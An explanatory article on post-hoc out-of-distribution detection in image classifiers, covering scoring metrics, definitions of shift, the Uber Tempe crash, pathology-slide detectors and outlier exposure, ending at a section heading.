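# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection in deep classifiers, and why a model cannot express what it is unaware of

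## How a classifier answers and what counts as out of distribution

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations. Training on labelled examples sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Such networks tend to do well on inputs like their training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify inputs unlike those examples, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a widely used survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the name to 2017. Post-hoc methods take a trained classifier and, without changing its weights, compute a warning signal from its internal computations.

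### Features, logits and softmax

It helps to cut the network just before its last layer, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) do in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Everything before the cut is the encoder, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features. (ResNet-50, a network that turns up in many experiments, produces 2,048 of them.) The last layer turns the features into one raw score for each known label, and these raw scores are the logits. In most networks the logit for label k is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

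z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the feature vector, and w_k and b_k are the learned weights and constant for label k. The pixels affect the last layer's output only through h.

A function called softmax then converts the K logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Every exponential is positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so for any image the results are positive and add up to one.

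Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an airplane. Suppose its logits are 1 for cat and 3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.12 for cat and 0.88 for dog. The two must sum to 1, so no probability can go to "neither". Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Only their difference matters, so logits of −9 and −7 would give the same probabilities. The 0.88 is best read as the probability of a dog assuming that the picture shows a cat or a dog, which is false for the airplane. In practice, networks often assign high probabilities to such answers.

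### Two kinds of shift

Training examples are samples from a distribution, a pattern of which images turn up, how often, and with which labels. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This definition does not specify how different the other distribution must be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a paper that sets out a common test suite for detectors. Under their definition, a distribution counts as OOD if some set of regions contains nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. If the training set is a collection of labelled animal photographs, photographs of cars pass this test, but photographs of animals at dusk probably fail it, since any large collection will contain a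 few.

The definition is hard to apply because researchers have only samples from the distribution. They usually treat the held-out test images of the training dataset as ID and another dataset as OOD. How the two datasets differ then matters a lot, and the literature groups these differences by how they affect the labels.

Semantic shift introduces classes for which the model has no label, such as the airplane, so the classifier cannot answer correctly. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, and the classifier may still be right. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate covariate shift with drawings of dogs beside natural images of them.

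The line between a new class and a covariate shift is only as clear as the labels. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. The cat could count as a new class, or, if the network has learned to tell animals from vehicles, as an unusual-looking animal, which would make the shift covariate. This ambiguity caused practical problems when they assembled images from classes outside the thousand in the standard ImageNet collection. They had to exclude "frozen dessert" because ice cream was already a known class, and "aqualung" because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, another known class. Even after automatic filtering, choosing 637 usable classes took them twenty hours of looking at pictures.

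OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near and a handwritten digit is far. Zhang and colleagues group their smaller datasets by content in this way, but ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so for ImageNet they group by how badly existing detectors perform. Under that grouping, near-OOD inputs are harder to detect by definition. Inputs that resemble the training data more closely are not always harder to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and then tested detectors on photographs with ink marks. Most detectors did better on red ink, which looks like the lesions, than on black or green ink, which does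 not.

Several neighbouring problems have similar names:

- Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single lump and need not tell a cat from a dog. Its target may be a scratch on a factory part, or, as Li and colleagues point out, a rare input from the very same distribution.
- Open-set recognition asks a classifier to sort the known classes and reject unknown ones. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues regards this as the same problem with different testing customs: open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets.
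- Generalisation under shift is the effort to get the label right on covariate-shifted inputs, where a detector might have raised an alarm.

### Scores and thresholds

A post-hoc detector computes one number for each input, called the detection score. A higher score means the detector treats the input as more likely to be ID. The system accepts the classifier's answer if the score reaches a threshold and flags the input otherwise. Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID inputs.

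AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose five ID inputs score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD inputs score 7.5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The 9 and the 8 are each higher than all five OOD scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than four, and the 3 is higher than two. The ID score is therefore higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, and the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

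A threshold of 6 accepts four of the five ID inputs and one of the five OOD inputs, the one that scored 7.5. The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 3, where it also accepts three OOD inputs. A single low-scoring ID input therefore raises the rate of wrong acceptances from 20% to 60%, even though the detector's AUROC looks respectable. AUROC combines results across all possible thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

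Zhang and colleagues, among others, give OOD inputs the higher scores and treat them as the positives. This doesn't change AUROC, but a "false positive" is then an ID input that the detector has flagged as OOD, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### A dog in the fog

Should a detector flag a photograph of a dog in fog if the classifier was trained only on pictures of cats and dogs in clear weather? The photograph shows a known class, but in conditions that don't appear in the training pictures.

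A blurry photo of a dog usually doesn't count as OOD if dogs are a known class. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier should still recognise the dog. In what they call full-spectrum testing, covariate-shifted images of known classes count as ID, and a detector is penalised for flagging them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which introduced this kind of test, argues that treating such images as OOD contradicts the aim of building models that generalise beyond their training data. The convention is still in use, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test on the same terms.

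*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that some studies count all covariate-shifted inputs as ID, some count them all as OOD, and more recent ones divide them case by case. Counting them all as OOD can be reasonable in some settings. The 2021 survey makes an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a model should answer only for inputs that match its training distribution exactly. Anthony and colleagues likewise count their ink-marked photographs as OOD, because the ink makes the classifier perform worse even though it doesn't change whether a lesion is benign or malignant.

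Fog also comes in degrees, and it is hard to say at what point an image stops being ID. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem with brightness. As small photographs of everyday objects and animals were brightened in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't determine at which step the images become OOD. The paper also questions whether a badly washed-out picture of a dog should keep the label "dog". If fog hides the animal completely, the label is no longer correct, and the shift no longer fits the definition of covariate shift.

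Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should flag whatever this classifier gets wrong, regardless of where the image came from. If f(x) is the classifier's answer and y is the true label, the detector should accept x when f(x) = y and flag it otherwise. Guérin and colleagues had made much the same proposal a year earlier, under the name "out-of-model-scope" detection. By this definition, the detector should always flag the airplane, since neither available label is right. It should flag the foggy dog only if the classifier calls it a cat, so the same photograph might not need a flag with a better classifier.

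Averly and Chao support this by testing the two blanket policies on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the pictures correctly, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, labelled 60.6% correctly. Accepting every picture would therefore let through many errors, and rejecting every picture would discard many correct answers. Rejecting them all also proved difficult. With the largest softmax probability as the detection score and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, 71.6% of the unfamiliar pictures were accepted on the standard network and 92.3% on the CLIP network. The CLIP network classified the new styles more accurately, but its scores were less useful for detecting them. That is a failure if the goal is to detect a change of style, but partly good news if the goal is to detect errors. The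 CLIP network still accepted at least 31.7% of the pictures with a wrong label, since it accepted 92.3% and labelled only 60.6% correctly.

The error-based definition also covers mistakes on perfectly ordinary inputs. In the brightness experiment the network misread 6.3% of the unaltered test images. A perfect detector under the distribution-based definition would accept every one of them, because they are ID. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set often contains images that the finished classifier gets wrong. If the detector's job is to keep wrong answers away from the brakes of a car, this seems to me-

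rit more weight than the question of where an image came from.

The choice of definition changes a detector's measured quality even when the detector stays the same. If the classifier had misclassified the ID input that scored 3 in the example above, the error-based definition would count that input among those to flag. The four remaining ID inputs would then score higher than the six inputs to flag in 22 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC would rise from 0.80 to 0.92.

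The error-based definition has its own drawbacks. Perfect error detection is as hard as perfect classification, at least with two labels, because if a picture is known to show a cat or a dog, reliably flagging the answer "cat" as wrong amounts to answering "dog". The definition also groups together failures that need different fixes. A misclassified dog calls for better training pictures, whereas an airplane calls for a new label or a human. Partly for this reason, *ImageNet-OOD* by Yang and colleagues keeps the detection of new classes as a separate goal, since a system that collects data and keeps learning has to find out which classes it lacks. The distribution-based definition, restricted to semantic shift, is the right one for that purpose, and under it the foggy dog should not be flagged.

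Engineers may be able to handle fog outside the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They distinguish OOD inputs from breaches of the operating conditions for which the system was designed. If the specification rules out fog, then fog is a breach regardless of the network's output, and a weather check can detect it. If the specification allows fog but the training images contain none, a foggy image is OOD by their definition. Checks on operating conditions work for hazards that the designers foresaw and can measure, and an object of an unseen class is usually not such a hazard.

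## Why driving and medical systems need to detect unfamiliar inputs

A wrong label can cause harm when software or a person acts on it. In a driving system, the label feeds software that predicts where an object will go next and plans the car's path around it. In a hospital, it may influence which treatment a doctor considers. The software or doctor usually receives a label and perhaps a probability, and neither shows whether the classifier was trained on anything like the input. If a picture of an airplane and a picture of a dog are both labeled "dog" with 88% probability, the two outputs are identical.

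An OOD alarm signals that an input is unfamiliar. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the two standard examples of where this is needed. One is a diagnostic model that mistakes an unknown disease for a known one, and the other is a driving algorithm that should return control to a human when it meets an unknown scene. The two settings differ mainly in how much time they allow. A pathologist can look at a flagged slide later that day, but a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so it may have to slow down before anyone has identified an unfamiliar object.

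### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

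The car combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, and used the label to predict the object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It predicted that "other" objects would not move, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been.

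| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
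| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

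An OOD detector that triggered braking could have saved the woman's life. The car already had a crude detector in the label "other", which first appeared 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away, but the system was designed to assume that an unidentified object would not move. A rough calculation suggests that braking when the label first appeared, within Uber's own limits, would have stopped the car in a little over 40 metres. The existing label could therefore also have saved her if Uber had attached a different response to it.

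A separate detection score might have added information while the system labelled the woman "vehicle" or "bicycle". It is unclear whether the score would have dropped then, or whether it should have. Pedestrians were a known class, so this was not a semantic shift. The training data may have lacked people pushing bicycles across dark roads, but that would be a covariate shift, and full-spectrum testing penalises a detector for flagging covariate shifts. Under Averly and Chao's error-based definition, the detector should have flagged the woman throughout, because every label was wrong.

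No detector could have fixed the other causes. The software discarded the tracking history, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test setup also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. An alert 5.2 seconds before impact might have made the operator look back at the road, unless she had already learned to ignore such alerts.

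Uber mostly changed how the software used its labels. The revised software kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and braked hard without the pause. Uber then simulated the crash with the new version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case it already knew about. It also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

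### What a car can do after an alarm

Handing control to a human works best when the system can predict the need for it. Uber's test cars alerted the operator to take over before they left their mapped area, and slowed down if the operator did not respond. When a fault was sudden, the alert came only as the system switched itself off. An unfamiliar object in the road is usually more like a sudden fault, and the person alerted may need several seconds to understand the scene.

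A car without a driver needs another fallback, which engineers and regulators call a minimal risk condition. An Arizona order of March 2018, which the NTSB quotes, describes it as "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". But stopping is not always safe. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so there is no evidence that an alarm caused them, but the crashes show how dangerous an unnecessary stop can be. Slowing down a little and leaving more room is much less dangerous if the alarm is false, and still gives the car more time to respond if it is real.

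The alarm also has to reach the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system behaves in poor visibility. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a July report from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes the investigation. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. These are covariate shifts, like the dog in the fog. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the system's warning for degraded conditions from red to yellow and removed its sound. As of July the agency had not established whether the change contributed to any crash. If it did, improving the detection score alone would not have solved the problem.

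Some driving failures involve nothing unfamiliar. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo cars had passed stopped buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo had updated its software a year earlier to fix the problem, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA has yet to determine the cause, but school buses are common on American roads, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have found little to flag.

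### Skin photographs and pathology slides

Hospitals can catch some unfamiliar images from the file records, which show when an image comes from a new scanner or another clinic. The records don't show whether a skin photograph contains ink marks or a colour chart, both of which are common in clinical practice, so a detector has to examine the image itself. Anthony and colleagues sorted a public collection of skin photographs by hand, trained their classifiers on 25,266 pictures without rulers, ink or colour charts, and tested the detectors on 2,358 pictures with ink and 8,964 with a colour chart. When a detector flags ink, a nurse can wipe it off and take another photograph.

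A harder case is a patient whose disease the classifier has no label for. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested this with more than 14,700 scanned tissue slides from five large collections. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,293 slides to assign one of two labels, adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two most common subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer.

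The OOD slides ranged from tissue with an obviously different stain to adenocarcinomas of the breast, colon and pancreas, which have nearly the same microscopic structure as lung adenocarcinoma. Kahya and colleagues compared 40 existing detectors with their own, called ZIO. All of them worked from the same numerical summaries of the slides, produced by a large model trained on pathology images and text. ZIO builds a reference point for each known cancer from one example slide and a written description, then scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest reference point. It does not use the two-label classifier.

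The table gives the FPR95, in percent, for ZIO and two existing detectors, the largest softmax probability and the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a slide's features are from those of the training slides.

| OOD slides | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different stain | 76.5 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 84.2 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
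| Colon cancer | 85.3 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 79.0 | 51.1 | 18.9 |
| Breast cancer | 82.3 | 41.6 | 22.6 |

The softmax score failed to flag more than three quarters of the slides in every row, including those with a different stain. ZIO did far better, but unevenly. Its FPR95 was 37.7% for uterine cancer, which the study classes as far-OOD, and 6.4% for colon cancers from the same collection, which it classes as near-OOD.

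Other lung conditions are a more realistic test, because a lung cancer classifier is less likely to be given a slide of another organ. On benign lung conditions that resemble cancer, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the Mahalanobis score. On rare lung cancers, such as small-cell carcinoma, ZIO's AUROC fell to 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the Mahalanobis score. A miss matters most for these rare cancers, because small-cell carcinoma needs different treatment from either of the cancers the classifier was trained to recognize. Retraining with more labels is expensive and requires enough examples, and some of the rare brain tumours in the same study had only about a dozen slides each.

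ZIO's results also depended heavily on the model that summarised the slides. The figures above come from a model that summarises a whole slide at once. Kahya and colleagues also tried one that summarises small patches separately, and ZIO then combined the patches that best matched each known cancer. With the patch model, ZIO's FPR95 on one collection of colon cancer slides rose from 6.4% to 80.0%. The scoring step also changed a little, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. The patch version also did worse on the brain tumours, and Kahya and colleagues suggest this is because separate patches lack the wider tissue context needed to tell similar cancers apart.

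### What regulators ask for

Anthony and colleagues note that US and EU regulatory guidance has stressed the need for machine learning systems to handle OOD inputs. They cite, among other texts, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act adopted in 2024 does not mention OOD detection by name, but its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve this. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A detector could help meet both requirements, but the articles leave the choice of method to the developer and set no minimum detection rate.

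US guidance on automated driving was looser still when the NTSB reviewed it in 2019. NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed twelve safety elements, including detecting and responding to objects and events, defining the conditions in which the system may operate, and falling back to a minimal risk condition. It said little about how to achieve any of them, and developers could choose whether to submit a safety assessment. The NTSB recommended making these assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them. Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition, but had no process for checking this. It did not require the statement for cars with an operator on board, so Uber never submitted one.

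Rules of this kind require a developer to plan for situations the system can't handle reliably. They don't specify how often the system must detect these situations, or how many false alarms it may raise in doing so.

### When most alarms are false

Benchmark tests usually contain a large share of OOD inputs. When Kahya and colleagues tested detectors on breast cancers from one collection, 650 of the 1,453 slides (about 45%) were OOD. The share is usually much smaller in a working system, so an alarm from the same detector is more likely to be false.

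Suppose a detector receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95 is 60%, meaning it also accepts 60% of OOD inputs. The detector raises false alarms on 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. It flags 400 of the OOD inputs and misses the other 600. About 1 in 126 of its 50,350 alarms is real.

In general, if a fraction r of inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a fraction c of the OOD inputs and a fraction f of the ID inputs, then

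share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

In the example r is 0.001, c is 0.4 and f is 0.05. With the same detector and the same threshold, the result depends heavily on r:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 40,000 | 45,000 | 47% |
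| 50% | 200,000 | 25,000 | 89% |

A better detector at the same threshold would not change the first row much. Even if it caught all 1,000 OOD inputs, accepting only 95% of ID inputs would still produce 49,950 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 51 would be real. A detector that still catches 400 OOD inputs could flag only 400 of the 999,000 ID inputs, or 0.04%, if half of its alarms are to be real. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs a detector would catch at such a lenient threshold. Anyone choosing a detector for deployment needs that figure and an estimate of how often OOD inputs occur.

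Some of the false alarms may still be useful, because the classifier may have mislabelled some of the low-scoring ID inputs. The arithmetic above counts these alarms as false because it uses the distribution-based definition.

The 600 misses matter as much as the false alarms. Overall, 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and among the inputs the detector accepts, about 1 in 1,583 still is. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar. A system that drove faster or skipped a human check because there was no alarm could be more dangerous than one with no detector.

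In the example, there are about 125 false alarms for every real one, so a response is worthwhile only if acting on one real alarm prevents more harm than 125 unnecessary responses cause. Rechecking a slide may meet that condition. Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 lung slides a year, ten of which show a cancer that the classifier has no label for, and uses a detector with ZIO's FPR95 on pancreatic cancer, 18.9%. A pathologist would have to recheck about 508 slides a year, roughly ten a week, to find eight of the ten. That workload is tolerable if a recheck takes a few minutes, although the rare lung cancers that the laboratory would most want to find are harder for ZIO to detect than pancreatic cancer.

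An emergency stop in traffic would almost certainly fail the test. A car also processes far more inputs than a laboratory. If it classified the object ahead ten times a second and the detector flagged 5% of ordinary inputs, there would be a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can remove isolated false alarms by requiring the score to stay low over several images in a row before the car reacts. But successive images show almost the same scene, so an ordinary object that scores low once is likely to score low again. Waiting also brings the car closer to the object. At 45 mph, it travels another 20 metres during a one-second delay, which is as long as the pause in Uber's software.

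## Adding a detector after training or building it in

Training-time methods change how the classifier learns so that unfamiliar inputs stand out more clearly. Post-hoc methods are more convenient, but they have to work with the features the classifier already has, which only further training can change.

### What counts as post-hoc

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, define post-hoc methods as those that need neither retraining nor OOD examples. The weights stay fixed, and the detector computes its score from the features, the logits or other internal values. It may still use the training data. For example, a score that measures an input's distance from the training features needs those features or a summary of them. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, therefore separate methods with a calibration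 step after training, such as the Mahalanobis score, from methods that work only at inference, such as the largest softmax probability. Both kinds of method are post-hoc because neither changes the weights.

Some methods alter the network's activations while it processes an input. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large feature values before they reach the last layer. These methods are still post-hoc because they don't change the stored weights.

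Ensembles can be post-hoc or training-time methods. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is post-hoc because it combines several scores from one trained classifier. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so someone with a single finished classifier would have to train the others. This makes it a training-time method, even though the original classifier's weights never change.

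A system that updates only its alarm threshold is post-hoc, but test-time adaptation is not, because it keeps adjusting the network's weights on the inputs the network receives in use.

It is harder to decide whether a second network trained as a detector counts as post-hoc. OpenGAN trains one to tell known classes from unknown ones, and Zhang and colleagues list it as post-hoc because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point out in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that OpenGAN also uses real images of unknown classes to choose the best version of the detector. That breaks the condition about OOD examples. A detector network that reads the raw image is not post-hoc in any useful sense, because its score doesn't come from the classifier. For the same reason, it could detect differences that the classifier has discarded.

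### The case for leaving the weights alone

The most obvious advantage of adding a detector after training is that it takes less computation. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes post-hoc methods as especially valuable where training is computationally demanding. Some training-time methods need so much computation that Zhang and colleagues could not run three of them on ImageNet. Others need fairly little. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) adapted already trained image classifiers with ten more passes through the data.

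Post-hoc methods can also be slow to run. When Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images, the largest softmax probability and ReAct added little to the network's normal running time. Searching for the nearest training features and ASH, a method that prunes and rescales features, both increased it by orders of magnitude. In a car that classifies the scene ten times a second, a slow detector could be a bigger problem than extra training, which is done only once.

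The second advantage is that the classifier keeps its accuracy. In the same benchmark, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 95.06% of the test images correctly whichever post-hoc detector accompanied it. The detector cannot change this figure as long as the system takes its labels from the unaltered activations. The whole system may still give fewer correct labels, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects the other 5%, and the classifier may have labelled many of those correctly.

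Training-time methods usually lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, but some lower it much more. UDG, which trains on unlabelled outliers, cut accuracy on a 200-class subset of ImageNet from 86.4% to 68.1%. RotPred, which trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as its class, slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.

If adding a detector can't change the classifier's labels, earlier tests of the classifier remain valid, and a developer should not need to certify it again. The product as a whole still needs new tests, because an alarm that can stop a car or send a slide back to a pathologist changes what the system does. These tests have to cover the threshold, the rate of false alarms and the response. Uber's one-second pause shows how much a badly chosen response can matter.

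Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) write in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that another advantage of post-hoc methods is that they don't need the original training data. This is true of scores that use only the logits, but a developer cannot set up the Mahalanobis score or nearest-neighbour search from a downloaded model alone. Storage can also be a burden. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so storing 2,048 features for each, at four bytes per number, takes nearly 10 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues add that stored features expose the training data to privacy attacks, which is a serious drawback if the training images came from patients.

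A post-hoc detector is easy to replace, but the new one may not suit the network. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ASH and ReAct were the two best detectors on ResNet-50, but both did much worse on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Krumpl and colleagues tried 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that the best choice depended on how each version had been trained.

### The data that a post-hoc detector still needs

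Every detector needs a threshold, and setting one requires ID inputs that the classifier did not train on. If an engineer picks the threshold that accepts 95 of 100 held-out images, the true acceptance rate will typically differ from 95% by about two percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for 1,000 images. The engineer needs far more data if false alarms must be rare. In the earlier example, the threshold had to flag only 0.04% of ID inputs, and a sample of 2,500 would contain just one such input on average.

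Many scores also have settings, such as the level at which ReAct cuts off large features. Researchers often tune these settings on OOD examples, even though post-hoc methods are meant to use none. Krumpl and colleagues include this condition in their definition, yet they tuned the settings on a held-out set containing both ID and OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did the same. For ImageNet they used 1,763 images from a collection that also supplied one of their OOD test sets, though they kept the classes separate. This is still better than the practice in several earlier studies, which tuned their detectors on the test images themselves.

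A developer who doesn't know what will turn up in use can't confidently build such a tuning set, so published results may be somewhat optimistic. Some detectors avoid this problem. Using the largest softmax probability as the score requires no tuning, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that tunes itself by masking some of the logits of ID inputs, without outside data.

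### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on its normal task and, at the same time, on a large collection of unrelated images for which it should have no preferred label. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2018. For a classifier with K labels, training minimises

L = E_in[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) · (log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. E_in is an average over labelled training images x, and p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label y. The term is zero if that probability is always 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

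The second term is an average over the outlier images x′, which need no labels. It is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. For the airplane shown to the cat and dog classifier, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, the term is about 1.13. If both probabilities were 0.5, it would be about 0.69, the minimum for two labels. Training therefore pushes the network to be less confident that the airplane is a dog.

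The number λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, chosen so that the classifier would lose almost no accuracy. After training, they used the largest softmax probability as the detection score, as in post-hoc detection, but training with outliers had changed the network. The encoder has to produce different features for outliers and dogs so that the network can give outliers equal probabilities for every class while still making confident predictions for dogs.

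For CIFAR-10, with outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection, it rose from 0.649 to 0.922. The test images came from different datasets than the outliers, so the networks had not simply memorised what to reject. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs.

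However, the outliers have to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

### The cost of teaching doubt

A network that has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar images may also become unsure about familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog. Li and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using images from 597 ImageNet classes as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. But it cut the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes.

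The harm may not always be this great. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.4 percentage points with the same type of network, training set and outliers. Training details probably explain part of the gap. Still, Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with larger networks. They counted an accepted input as a success if its label was right, and a flagged input as a success if it was OOD and its label was wrong. Using the largest softmax probability as the score, they found an average success rate over all thresholds of 0.661 with normal training and 0.623 with outlier exposure.

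This could be a bad trade-off for a car. Fog and darkness are much more common on the road than objects of a new class, and a classifier that recognises fewer pedestrians in fog is more dangerous even if it is better at detecting a sofa on the road.

### An extra class for everything else

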